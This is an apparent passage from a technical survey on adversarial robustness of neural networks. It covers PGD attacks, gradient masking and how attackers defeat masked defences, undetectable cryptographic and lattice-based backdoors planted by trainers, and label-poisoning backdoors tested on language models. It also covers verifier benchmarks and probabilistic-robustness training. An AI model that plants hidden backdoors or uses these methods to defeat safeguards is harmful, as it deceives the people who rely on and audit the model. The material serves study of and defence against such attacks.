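If the score is linear, this step is the worst perturbation in the box, so if it doesn't produce a violation, the box contains none. That guarantee doesn't hold for ordinary networks, because their slopes change with the input as ReLU units switch on and off.

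Keeping the network's weights secret gives little protection if an outsider can still see the score. The outsider can recover the same slopes with 3,073 runs of the network, by slightly raising one input value at a time and recording how the score changes. This takes roughly a thousand times as much computation as backpropagation, but far less than $10^{167}$ random draws.

If the limit is on straight-line distance instead of the change to each value, the best direction for a linear score is the gradient itself, not its signs. Sutton and colleagues also use the gradient in their model of two overlapping balls of data. Their classifier outputs 0 on one side of a flat boundary and 1 on the other, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. They replace the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve and prove in Theorem 7 that, with probability 1, the gradient of the loss at a random data point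 gives the most direct path across the boundary.

In the same model, one search can find a perturbation that causes errors on many inputs. If the data are uniformly distributed in 10,000 dimensions, a perturbation that pushes one data point more than 0.1 past the boundary has a probability above 99.999% of also causing an error on a second random point of the same class.

### Many steps

When the slopes vary, a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient ascent takes small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one. (The literature usually calls it projected gradient descent, or PGD.) It starts at $x_0$ or at a random point in the region and repeats three operations:

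1. Compute the gradient of the score at the current point.
2. Move each value by a small step $\tau$ in the direction that raises the score.
3. If the new point lies outside the region, replace it with the nearest point inside.

The third operation is the projection, written $\Pi$ below. For a box, it resets any value that has changed by more than $\eta$ to the limit. For a ball of radius $R$, it shortens the total displacement from $x_0$ to length $R$. One round is then

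$$x^{(j+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(j)}+\tau\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla s(x^{(j)})\big)\Big).$$

The search stops when the score reaches zero or when it runs out of steps. If it runs out of steps, testers often restart it from another random point. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used between 100 and 10,000 steps. They consider using an iterative method far more important than the exact choice of optimiser.

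For an example where one step fails and several succeed, let every input range from −1 to 1, start at 0, and take the score

$$s(x)=0.1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|x_i-0.4|,$$

which a ReLU network can compute exactly. Every slope is positive at the start. A single step of size 1 sends every value to 1, where the score is −0.5. Steps of size 0.1 take the values to 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3, where the score reaches zero, so the search succeeds in three steps.

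With 3,072 inputs, the violations in this example fill less than $10^{-1700}$ of the box. Changing the 0.1 in the formula to 0.01 lowers their share to below $10^{-4800}$, and the search then takes four steps instead of three.

### Flat and misleading scores

It's easy to spoil this search without removing any violations. Replace the score with

$$s'(x)=\max\big(s(x),\,-0.05\big).$$

This score is zero or above at exactly the same inputs, so the violations and their fraction are unchanged. At the starting point, the old score is −0.3, while the new one is −0.05 and stays there for some distance in every direction. All the slopes are therefore zero, and the search never moves. Random restarts don't help, because the old score at a random point is nearly always close to −0.48, where the new score is also flat. Multi-level splitting, which steers random samples towards higher scores in stages,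 would fail for the same reason.

With one extra ReLU unit, a three-step search no longer works. But anyone who can inspect the network can read the value just before that unit and use it to guide the search instead.

Several published defences against adversarial examples worked in much this way. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the violations remain but the gradient no longer leads to them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network, and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. The causes were processing steps with no proper gradient, random changes to the input or network, and long chains of computation in which gradients become vanishingly small or extremely large.

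An attacker can work around each cause by substituting a smooth approximation when computing slopes, averaging the gradient over the randomness, or rewriting the problem in variables that avoid the long chain. These changes cut accuracy under attack to 9% or less for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the other. Adversarial training, a different defence, trains the network to give correct answers on the violations that a gradient search finds. It did not mask gradients, and the tested version kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

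Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masking. One is that a gradient search finds no violation near an image but a random sample of 100,000 or more nearby points does, in which case the gradient is probably at fault. Another is that the search still fails when there is no limit on the size of the change, since violations must then exist. Other researchers began to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case of masking.

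A search can also get stuck at a local peak where the score is still below zero, which is one reason to restart it from many random points.

### Whole-number inputs

A gradient describes the effect of arbitrarily small changes, but some inputs can only change in steps. Text consists of separate symbols, and digital images store brightness as whole numbers. A search can treat these inputs as continuous and then round the result. This often works for images with 256 brightness levels, but it fails if a violation depends on many terms cancelling almost exactly.

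*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies violations of this kind. Its networks first multiply the $n$ input values by a fixed matrix $A$ of random Gaussian numbers, which compresses them to $k<n$ values. The later layers can neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. A violation here is a pair of different inputs with almost identical outputs, such as two different photographs that a matching system treats as the same.

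The inputs $x$ and $x+z$ form such a pair if $Az$ is close to zero. If the entries of $z$ can be any real numbers, elementary linear algebra easily gives a $z$ with $Az=0$. If they must be whole numbers of limited size, no efficient algorithm can find a $z$ that brings $Az$ anywhere near as close to zero as the best possible $z$ does, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard to solve. These problems concern regular grids of points in many dimensions, and recent encryption standards depend on similar assumptions.

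Yet suitable choices of $z$ almost certainly exist. Of the $2^n$ ways to fill $z$ with +1 and −1, typically a few make every entry of $Az$ no larger than about $\sqrt n\,2^{-n/k}$. An honestly trained network of this type therefore contains violations that nobody can feasibly find, even knowing all the weights.

### Violations behind a secret key

In the last example, nobody has a shortcut, but someone who controls a network's training can create one for themselves. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets its owner change the network's answer on any input by altering the input slightly.

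The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which can produce a valid signature for any message, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Producing a valid signature without the secret key is infeasible. The trainer adds a signature check alongside the ordinary classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's output. Otherwise, the network returns the classifier's output unchanged.

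Suppose the signature occupies 256 bits and each message has exactly one valid signature. The region around any input consists of all $2^{256}$ settings of those bits, one of which triggers the backdoor. The fraction of violating inputs is about $10^{-77}$, yet every input has a violation that differs from it only in insignificant digits. The owner of the key can compute that violation directly.

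For anyone without the key, the score is flat, as in the clipped example, but here no earlier layer has a useful slope. A signature with 255 correct bits fails just like a random one. If any value inside the network showed that a guess was getting closer, an outsider could correct the signature bit by bit and break the scheme. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without the key, no efficient procedure can find any input on which the altered and original networks differ, even if it can read all the weights. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

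An expert who reads the weights might still notice that the network contains a signature check. The second construction avoids this for certain networks with one hidden layer. The trainer follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under a lattice assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from a clean one. So even if clean training always produced robust networks, no efficient verifier could reliably certify them. Such a verifier would certify clean networks but not backdoored ones, which would make it an efficient test for telling them apart.

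This backdoor is easier to copy than the first. The owner triggers it by adding the same secret vector to every input, so an outsider who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that outsiders without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples even stronger than those the key provides. An undetectable backdoor therefore doesn't necessarily give its owner exclusive access to violations.

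Their own construction does provide an exclusive advantage. The trainer picks $z$ first and then draws a random matrix for which $Az$ is tiny. When $k$ is much smaller than $n$, the result is so close to an ordinary random matrix that hardly any test can tell them apart, however much computing power it uses. The trainer can add $z$ to any input to get a violation. In a trial with 100 inputs, the planted $z$ brought $Az$ more than a hundred million times closer to zero than the best result from three other algorithms. (This planted $z$ was too strong for the proof of undetectability to cover it, though the matrix still passed a standard test for normally distributed entries.)

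Attackers who can only contribute training data have less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of training examples. To install such a backdoor, the training procedure must learn the trigger rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure, so any rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install.

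Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's model applied an easy rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. Both accuracies stayed near chance (50%) for a rule that gradient-based training cannot learn.

The proof assumes the defender starts with examples of working triggers, so it shows that a defender can work out the rule from known violations, but not that a tester can find the first one. In a separate experiment, the defender had to find examples by searching the model. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the text. The search worked for sets of up to eight strings, though it took some extra work from three strings onwards, and most runs failed with ten.

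Several of these results depend on lattice problems being hard, though the signature backdoor does not. Martin reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) that an internal version of Anthropic's AI model Claude had found new ways for a quantum computer to attack lattice-based encryption standards. The discovery poses no immediate threat to those standards, and three companion papers support the security of lattice-based systems.

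### Rarity and findability

Rarer violations can be easier to find. The violations in the linear box are at least $10^{89}$ times rarer than those behind the signature check, but a single gradient step reaches them.

| Case | Example | Violation fraction | Who can feasibly find a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | The two-input network | 87.7% | Anyone, by random sampling |
| Rare and easy to find | The linear score on a box | At most about $10^{-167}$ | Anyone who can see the score, in one step |
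| Rare and hard for everyone | An honest network with a random first layer and whole-number inputs | A few in $2^n$ choices of $z$ | Nobody |
| Rare and easy only with a secret | The signature backdoor | About $10^{-77}$ | The owner of the key |

A tester without the key can't distinguish the third case from the fourth by searching, because every search fails in both. The fourth is much riskier, since someone with the key can cause a failure at will. The tester can't distinguish them by the violation fraction either, and so also needs to know who trained the network and how.

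### Why a failed search is not a certificate

A failed search has checked only a finite number of points, whereas a certificate covers every point in the region. Random sampling can still bound the violation fraction, because its points are independent draws from the region. A failed gradient search gives no such bound, because its points follow the slope of the score and could all miss a violation that fills a large part of the region.

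In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks, with 10 to 75 inputs each, to have known violations that were hard to find. Each network had to give the wrong label at ten chosen points, each in its own region, and the right label at the other points that a gradient search reached in those regions. They then ran a much stronger search, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, followed by AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. These searches found no violation in 206 of the 260 regions, although every region contained one.

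The planted violations are hard to find partly because they lie very close to correctly labelled points. On one network with 25 inputs, the average distance was 0.00026, in regions 1 unit wide. A cube that extends that far around a planted point fills about $10^{-82}$ of its region, though the full patch of violations may be larger. No secret key protects these points. Verifiers found some of them but missed most within the 100-second limit.

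Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and a 2023 version of a third, Marabou, not only missed the violations in some of these regions but wrongly returned UNSAT (no violation). α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared software that handled one type of layer incorrectly, and its developers have since fixed it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a set of such problems, each with a planted violation, so an UNSAT answer on any of them probably means the verifier has a bug.

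## What do experiments show when both quantities are measured on the same network?

Experiments on trained image classifiers confirm that violations can be rare in random noise even when almost every image has one nearby. The gap varies greatly with the training method, and the flat-boundary formula often gives an inaccurate estimate of it.

### Attacking an image, then adding noise

Sutton and colleagues measured both quantities image by image. They divided CIFAR-10 into pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and trained a separate network to tell each pair apart. They did the same with German traffic signs and with Fashion MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. For ImageNet they used two ready-made networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, which choose among 1,000 labels.

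The attack computed the gradient once for each image and searched along it for the shortest step that changed the label. If it found such a step, of length ε, the researchers drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball around the image and recorded whether any of them fooled the network. They repeated this for balls of radius 2ε, 5ε and 10ε.

| Test images | Input values | Vulnerable to the attack | Fooled by noise up to 2ε | Up to 5ε | Up to 10ε |
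|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

The noise columns cover only the vulnerable images, and the first three rows give medians over several class pairs. Images from the training set gave similar results.

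The noise percentages count an image as fooled if even one of its 2,000 perturbations is a violation, so they are not violation fractions. If all the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images had the same violation fraction at 10ε, a fraction of 0.026% would produce the 40.57% in the table. The fractions surely differ between images, which makes the average higher than 0.026%. The corresponding minimum for ResNet50 is 0.0013%. The percentages also depend heavily on the number of perturbations tried. With 100 per image instead of 2,000, and a violation fraction of 0.026% for every image, noise would have fooled the CIFAR-10 networks on only 2.6% of the vulnerable images.

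### Why noise succeeds more often than a flat boundary predicts

If the boundary were flat and ε were the true distance to it, noise would almost never have fooled the network on CIFAR-10. At 10ε the violation fraction would be about $1.4\times10^{-8}$, and 2,000 draws would fool the network on 0.003% of vulnerable images. The measured rate is more than 10,000 times higher. At 5ε the prediction is below $10^{-24}$, compared with a measured 2.57%. For ImageNet at 10ε, the prediction is below $10^{-320}$, compared with a measured 2.5% for ResNet50.

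The attack probably overstates the distance to the nearest violation, because it follows a single direction and a search that recomputed the gradient after each step might find something closer. The violation fraction falls steeply with distance, so even a modest overestimate of the distance would make the predicted fraction much too small. With a flat boundary at 0.6ε, 2,000 draws of noise at 10ε would have about a 50% chance of fooling a CIFAR-10 network at least once. For noise at 5ε to have the same chance, the boundary would have to be at 0.3ε. The measured rates would make sense if roughly 40% of the vulnerable images had a violation within 0.6ε and a few per cent had one within 0.3ε.

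This explanation is less convincing for ImageNet, where the boundary would have to be at about 0.09ε for 2.5% of the images. The boundary may bend towards the image, or other parts of the boundary may be nearby in directions the gradient does not point. Strong noise can also change an image drastically, and the noise itself may raise the network's score for another label.

Fashion MNIST departs from the formula in the opposite direction at 10ε. With only 784 input dimensions, 2,000 draws would fool the network on about 99% of the vulnerable images if the boundary were flat, but the measured rate is 57.43%. An overstated ε can't explain this, because closer violations would raise the rate. For many of these images, the boundary must curve away, so violations fill less of the ball than they would with a flat boundary. The distance to one violation therefore doesn't reliably predict the violation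 fraction.

### Where the flat boundary fits well

Ford and colleagues found much better agreement when they used noise strong enough to cause errors regularly. For each test image, they found the level σ of Gaussian noise at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error within a distance of 1 from the image, using projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step gradient search. If the boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33σ from the image.

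The experiments covered five networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 images, one with ordinary training, one trained on noisy images and one trained adversarially. The other two classified ImageNet photographs, one with ordinary training and one trained on noisy images. Most of the images lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors further from the images than the formula predicts.

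These results are compatible with those of Sutton and colleagues, because a 1% error rate is much less sensitive to the distance to the boundary than a rate of one in a hundred million. If the boundary is 30% closer than estimated, an expected error rate of 1% becomes 5%, while an expected violation fraction of $1.4\times10^{-8}$ becomes $5\times10^{-5}$, nearly 4,000 times higher. Treating the boundary as flat is therefore a reasonable approximation for common errors, even though it is a poor one for very rare errors.

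Even for a single photograph, the formula can overestimate the distance to the closest error. Noise with σ = 0.08 made an ImageNet network label a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a "poodle" error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network labeled the image "indri", a kind of lemur.

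Ford and colleagues also measured distances from noisy images, to which the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies. They took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran PGD for 200 steps on each copy. The median distance to an error was close to the largest value that the inequality allows for the network's error rate. Rearranging the errors could therefore increase this distance only slightly, and training would have to lower the error rate to increase it much further.

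The exception was an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, which resisted small attacks but was less accurate under noise than an ordinarily trained one. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. When the noise turned random pixels black, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%.

Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a network can learn to round each pixel to one or the other. The attacks used in training could change a pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which isn't enough to push a black pixel past a threshold of 0.5. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has no such limit. It would push a black pixel past that threshold 4.8% of the time, or about 37 pixels in an all-black image. So the noise test mostly sampled inputs outside the region where training had made the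 classifier robust.

### Training on the worst few per cent of perturbations

Training can also target the violation fraction directly. The ceiling $u(\rho)$, which the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of perturbations, is hard to minimise, because it ignores the size of the losses above it and can change abruptly. Robey and colleagues therefore minimise the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. It is the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations:

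$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_{\alpha}\left\{\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\max(0,\;\ell(\delta)-\alpha)\big]\right\}.$$

In the earlier example, the loss is 0 on 99% of perturbations and 1,000 on the remaining 1%. At a tolerance of ρ = 0.05, the ceiling $u(\rho)$ is 0, but the conditional value at risk is 200, because one fifth of the worst 5% of perturbations have a loss of 1,000. The conditional value at risk is never lower than the ceiling, so lowering it also limits how high the ceiling can be. It equals the average loss when ρ = 1 and approaches the essential supremum as ρ approaches zero.

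For each training image, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw a set of random perturbations and compute the loss on each.
2. Adjust α until roughly a share ρ of those losses lie above it.
3. Change the network's weights to reduce the amounts by which the losses exceed α.

The algorithm learns only from perturbations that it draws at random, so it misses very rare violations.

Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8/255. They applied 100 uniform random perturbations to each image and separately attacked each image with PGD. In the table, an image counts as robust to 99% of perturbations if the network labelled it correctly under at least 99 of the 100.

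| Training on CIFAR-10 | Correct without perturbation | Robust to 99% of perturbations | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Ordinary, on noisy images | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Conditional value at risk | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The new method scored six percentage points higher than adversarial training on probabilistic robustness but 46 points lower under attack. Someone who compared the two networks on only one of these measures would choose the one that does worse on the other.

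The six-point lead comes from higher accuracy on unperturbed images, because an image counts as a failure in the third column if the network mislabels it without perturbation. Among the images that each network labels correctly before perturbation, about 94% were robust to 99% of perturbations after training on the conditional value at risk, compared with about 98% after adversarial training. The test is also coarse because it uses only a hundred draws. An image with violations on 2% of its neighbourhood, twice the tolerance, still passes about 40% of the time.

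The two measures diverge even more clearly on MNIST, where each pixel could change by up to 0.3. The share of images robust to 99% of perturbations was 96.66% after ordinary training, 98.34% after adversarial training and 98.54% for the new method. Accuracy under attack, in the same order, was 0.01%, 94.45% and 26.03%. Adversarial training lowered the violation fraction here, but not in the Gaussian test by Ford and colleagues, because here the random perturbations stayed within the limit used in training.

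Robey and colleagues also trained networks with different values of ρ and plotted their accuracy. As ρ decreased, accuracy under the PGD attack rose and accuracy on unperturbed images fell. They present this as evidence that ρ lets a designer choose any point between average-case and worst-case training, but later results with a different attack cast doubt on this interpretation.

### A comparison of 229 networks

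*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared many more training methods under one protocol. The benchmark covers 229 trained networks, seven datasets and ten network designs. Its four attacks are PGD with 10 and with 20 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack with 20 steps, and AutoAttack. Like PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack is a gradient search, but it follows a different score. The random tests use uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. Laplace noise produces more extreme values than Gaussian noise of the same variance.

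Several of the methods are variants of adversarial training. CLP and TRADES penalise differences between the network's outputs on an image before and after an attack. KL-PGD, a comparison method introduced with the benchmark, trains on attacks that make those outputs as different as possible. AT-PR aims to lower the violation fraction. It runs several attacks on each image and trains on the violation surrounded by the largest patch of other violations, because removing that patch should lower the fraction the most.

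The table gives results for ResNet-18, a widely used network design, on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are for uniform noise of up to 0.03 per colour value, close to 8/255. The last column is the one before it multiplied by the accuracy without perturbation, which converts it to a figure for all test images.

| Training | Correct without perturbation | Correct under Carlini–Wagner attack | Correct under uniform noise up to 0.12 | Robust to 99% of noise, among correctly labelled images | The same, among all images |
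|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 47.07% | 89.82% | 85% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.02% | 70.48% | 94.9% | 89% |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.91% | 0.0% | 68.27% | 92.56% | 83% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 49.18% | 94.85% | 98.01% | 82% |
| CLP | 81.47% | 51.05% | 94.54% | 97.88% | 80% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 47.06% | 94.72% | 98.14% | 86% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 47.39% | 95.46% | 98.24% | 85% |

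Every version of adversarial training improved both measures, while training on random perturbations improved only the violation fraction. Under uniform noise of up to 0.03, the average violation fraction among correctly labelled images was 2.36% after ordinary training, 0.88% after training on noise and 0.37% after PGD training. The difference grew with stronger noise. Under Gaussian noise at a level of 0.12, a PGD-trained network was 91.54% accurate, compared with 70.46% for a network trained on Gaussian noise.

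Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness as a side effect, and suggest that separate methods may have little practical value. That conclusion depends on excluding images that the network misclassifies before any noise is added. Robey and colleagues include those images, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a possible inconsistency. Both choices are reasonable, since excluding the images isolates the effect of the noise and including them measures how often the network is both right and stable. On the measure that includes them, simple training on noise ranks first and PGD training falls below ordinary training.

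Adversarially trained networks do better than the rest against both attacks and noise, but among the seven adversarial training methods, the ranking under attack is nearly the reverse of the ranking under noise. AT-PR came first at every noise level and last under AutoAttack, with 44.01% accuracy. CLP came first under AutoAttack, with 49.05%, and fifth under uniform noise of up to 0.12.

The network trained with conditional value at risk kept 41.79% accuracy under PGD with 10 steps and 33.45% with 20 steps, but 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. A violation exists near an image if any attack finds one, so the network's worst-case accuracy is zero, and the PGD results look like gradient masking. Gradient masking may also explain the rise in accuracy that Robey and colleagues saw at smaller values of ρ, since they attacked their networks only with PGD.

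In PRBench, Robey and colleagues' method took 61 seconds for each pass through the training images, compared with 22 to 36 seconds for the standard forms of adversarial training and 160 seconds for AT-PR. These times contradict Robey and colleagues' claim that their method needs considerably less computation than adversarial training.

### A newer method for lowering the fraction

Less than a year later, two of the benchmark's creators helped to develop another method aimed at the violation fraction. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from a bound on that fraction. Let $f$ be the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. They express the bound through the divergence between two distributions, but it reduces to Markov's inequality:

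$$p\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[f]}{f_{\min}},$$

where the average is over random perturbations and $f_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that any violation can have. At a violation, some wrong label is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct label has a probability of at most one half. The loss is then at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.0069 would therefore guarantee a violation fraction of at most 1%.

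Following the bound literally would mean minimising the average loss in noise, which is ordinary training on noisy images. The practical algorithm is closer to adversarial training. It generates each training perturbation with 100 gradient steps, adding a little random noise at each one. The steps favour a high loss and a small distance from the original image. The algorithm then weights each perturbed image in proportion to $e^{-\beta f}$, so that the most extreme examples count for less.

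The experiments cover 36 networks from nine training methods, two network designs and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and the similar, 100-class CIFAR-100). The PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks each ran for 20 steps and could change every colour value by up to 8/255. The random tests used 100 draws per image at noise scales from 0.1 to 0.2, three to six times that limit. So unlike the earlier tables, these results compare attacks in a small region with noise over a larger one.

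The new method had the highest accuracy on noisy images in all 16 comparisons, beating the best alternative by 0.12 to 3.54 percentage points, but it had the lowest accuracy under attack among the methods that train on multi-step attacks. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, its accuracy was 80.62% at the strongest noise and 32.53% under the PGD attack, compared with 77.03% and 45.80% for ordinary PGD training. The figures for MART, a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong, were 78.29% and 51.30%. MART had the highest accuracy under PGD on both datasets and with both network designs.

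This is therefore a poor trade for anyone who expects an attacker, because it gains about two points in noise but loses nearly 19 under attack. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss consistent with their aim, since the weights are designed to reduce the influence of the worst cases.

It is less clear that the weights produce the gain. With β set to 0.001, an example whose loss is higher by 5 gets only 0.5% less weight. Yet removing the weights lowered accuracy at the strongest noise by 3.14 points on the larger network with CIFAR-100, while making almost no difference on ResNet-18 with the same images. Such a slight change in weight seems unlikely to cause a three-point drop, and some of the drop may be ordinary variation between training runs. The same doubt applies to the method's smaller gains over other methods.

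### Does an improvement in one measure carry over to the other?

Worst-case training reduces the violation fraction much more reliably than training on noise improves worst-case robustness. The geometry suggests why. In a box that allows each of 3,072 colour values to change by 8/255, a flat boundary at a distance of 0.09 limits violations to about one random draw in a million, so training on noise has almost nothing left to correct. An attack in the same box can move the image by up to 1.74, about 20 times the distance to that boundary.

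Training on much stronger noise can help to some extent. Ford and colleagues trained networks on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.4 and found that errors moved further from the clean images, though adversarial training moved them more. But Sutton and colleagues found that training on large random perturbations of CIFAR-10 images did not make the images significantly less vulnerable to attack and greatly reduced accuracy.

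The advantage of worst-case training also depends on the kind of disturbance. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy under fog and low contrast, which are not random changes to separate pixels. At the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 85.7% accurate, an adversarially trained one 55.3%, and one trained on moderate Gaussian noise 19.4%. Training can therefore lower the violation fraction under pixel noise while raising it under another distribution.

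Attempts at worst-case training can also fail. The 2026 experiments included networks trained on attacks that take a single gradient step. On CIFAR-100, the larger of these networks had 0.00% accuracy under PGD. At the strongest noise, its accuracy was 5.26%, slightly below the ordinary network's 6.24%.

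## When does a small violation fraction rule out violations altogether?

A small violation fraction can rule out violations altogether if the score never changes too steeply, but this helps only when the network has few inputs. Otherwise, a designer has to change the system, either by replacing the network's answer with a majority vote of its answers on noisy copies of the input, or by relying on the network only in parts of the region that they have proved contain no violations.

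### A limit on the slope

Suppose that changing every input by at most $t$ changes the score by at most $Lt$. If an input $x^*$ violates the property with a score of $d$, then every input within $r=d/L$ of it has a score of at least

$$d-Lr=0,$$

and so is also a violation. A deep violation, meaning one with a high score, therefore always has a patch of other violations around it.

Let the region be a box with sides of length $2R$. If $x^*$ is near the middle, the patch is a smaller box with sides of length $2r$. If $x^*$ is in a corner, most of the patch lies outside the region, but a box with sides of length $r$ remains inside. In both cases, with $n$ inputs and $r$ no larger than $2R$,

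$$p\;\ge\;\left(\frac{r}{2R}\right)^{n}.$$

A violation fraction below this value rules out every violation with a score of $d$ or more.

Suppose $r/2R=0.1$. With five inputs, the bound is $10^{-5}$, and about 300,000 uniform random samples without a violation are enough to exclude violations that deep at 95% confidence. With 22 inputs, the required number is about $3\times10^{22}$. With 3,072 inputs, the bound is $10^{-3072}$, which is too small to reach by sampling in practice. At that size, a billion samples without a violation would exclude only scores above 99.4% of $2RL$, where $2RL$ is the most the score could change across the box.

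A small violation fraction never rules out the shallowest violations, because $r$ shrinks to zero as $d$ does. With five input dimensions, ruling out violations half as deep takes 32 times as many samples. A tester can rule out all violations by testing a stricter property, that scores stay below $-m$. If any violation exists, every input within $m/L$ of it scores at least $-m$. So if the share of inputs scoring at least $-m$ is below $(m/2RL)^n$, the region contains no violations. With five input dimensions and $m$ equal to a tenth of $2RL$, this again takes about 300,000 samples, but now every sample must score below $-m$. A network that often comes close to violating the original property would fail this test even if it never violated it.

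The tester also needs a reliable value for $L$. The tester can calculate one by multiplying limits for the separate layers, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that such limits tend to be very loose for expressive networks. For a network with five inputs, overestimating $L$ by a factor of ten multiplies the number of samples needed by 100,000.

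If a good slope limit $L$ is available, using it directly takes much less computation and doesn't require the violation fraction. An input with a score of $-m$ has no violation within a distance of $m/L$, so a single run of the network certifies that whole neighbourhood, whatever the number of inputs. Some researchers therefore design networks whose slope is limited by construction, and *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach up to a billion parameters.

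### Classifiers that agree with their neighbourhood

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, derive a worst-case guarantee without a slope limit. They show that a classifier with the best possible probabilistic robustness gives every input the most common label in that input's neighbourhood. For such a classifier, probabilistic robustness at any tolerance $\rho$ below one half implies worst-case robustness in a smaller neighbourhood.

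The reason is that nearby inputs have overlapping neighbourhoods. Let each neighbourhood be a box that extends $\eta$ in every direction. Moving its centre by $t$ in every input leaves a share $(1-t/2\eta)^n$ of the box in common with the old one, so the share of any label can change by at most

$$1-\left(1-\frac{t}{2\eta}\right)^{n}.$$

A label that starts with a share of at least $1-\rho$ keeps its majority as long as this change is less than $\tfrac12-\rho$, so the classifier gives the same answer.

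In their Corollary 3.6, Zhang and Sun state that the violation-free box extends $\eta\,(1-(2\rho)^{1/n})$ in every direction. At a tolerance of 1%, that is $0.54\eta$ with five inputs but only $0.0013\eta$ with 3,072. If $\eta$ is eight brightness levels, the guarantee for a CIFAR-10 image covers changes of about a hundredth of a level. No other digital image lies that close, so the guarantee is empty in practice. (Their illustration of the formula places the nearest error midway between two robust inputs with different labels. The overlap argument alone gives a box roughly half as wide with five inputs and a third as wide with 3,072.)

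Trained networks don't generally meet the condition either. Zhang and Sun took classifiers trained by three methods on four datasets and replaced each answer with a majority vote over 100 random neighbours. This raised probabilistic robustness in all twelve cases, by up to 5.3 percentage points. If the classifiers had already agreed with the majority in each neighbourhood, the vote would have made no difference apart from sampling error. This suggests that a designer who wants the guarantee should use the vote as the classifier.

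### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does this with Gaussian noise. Let $f$ be any classifier, such as a trained network. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+z)=c\big].$$

If the winning label has a probability of at least $p_A>\tfrac12$, Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ returns the same label for every input within straight-line distance

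$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, this distance is 1.16. A violation fraction of 1% in noise has become a guarantee with no exceptions.

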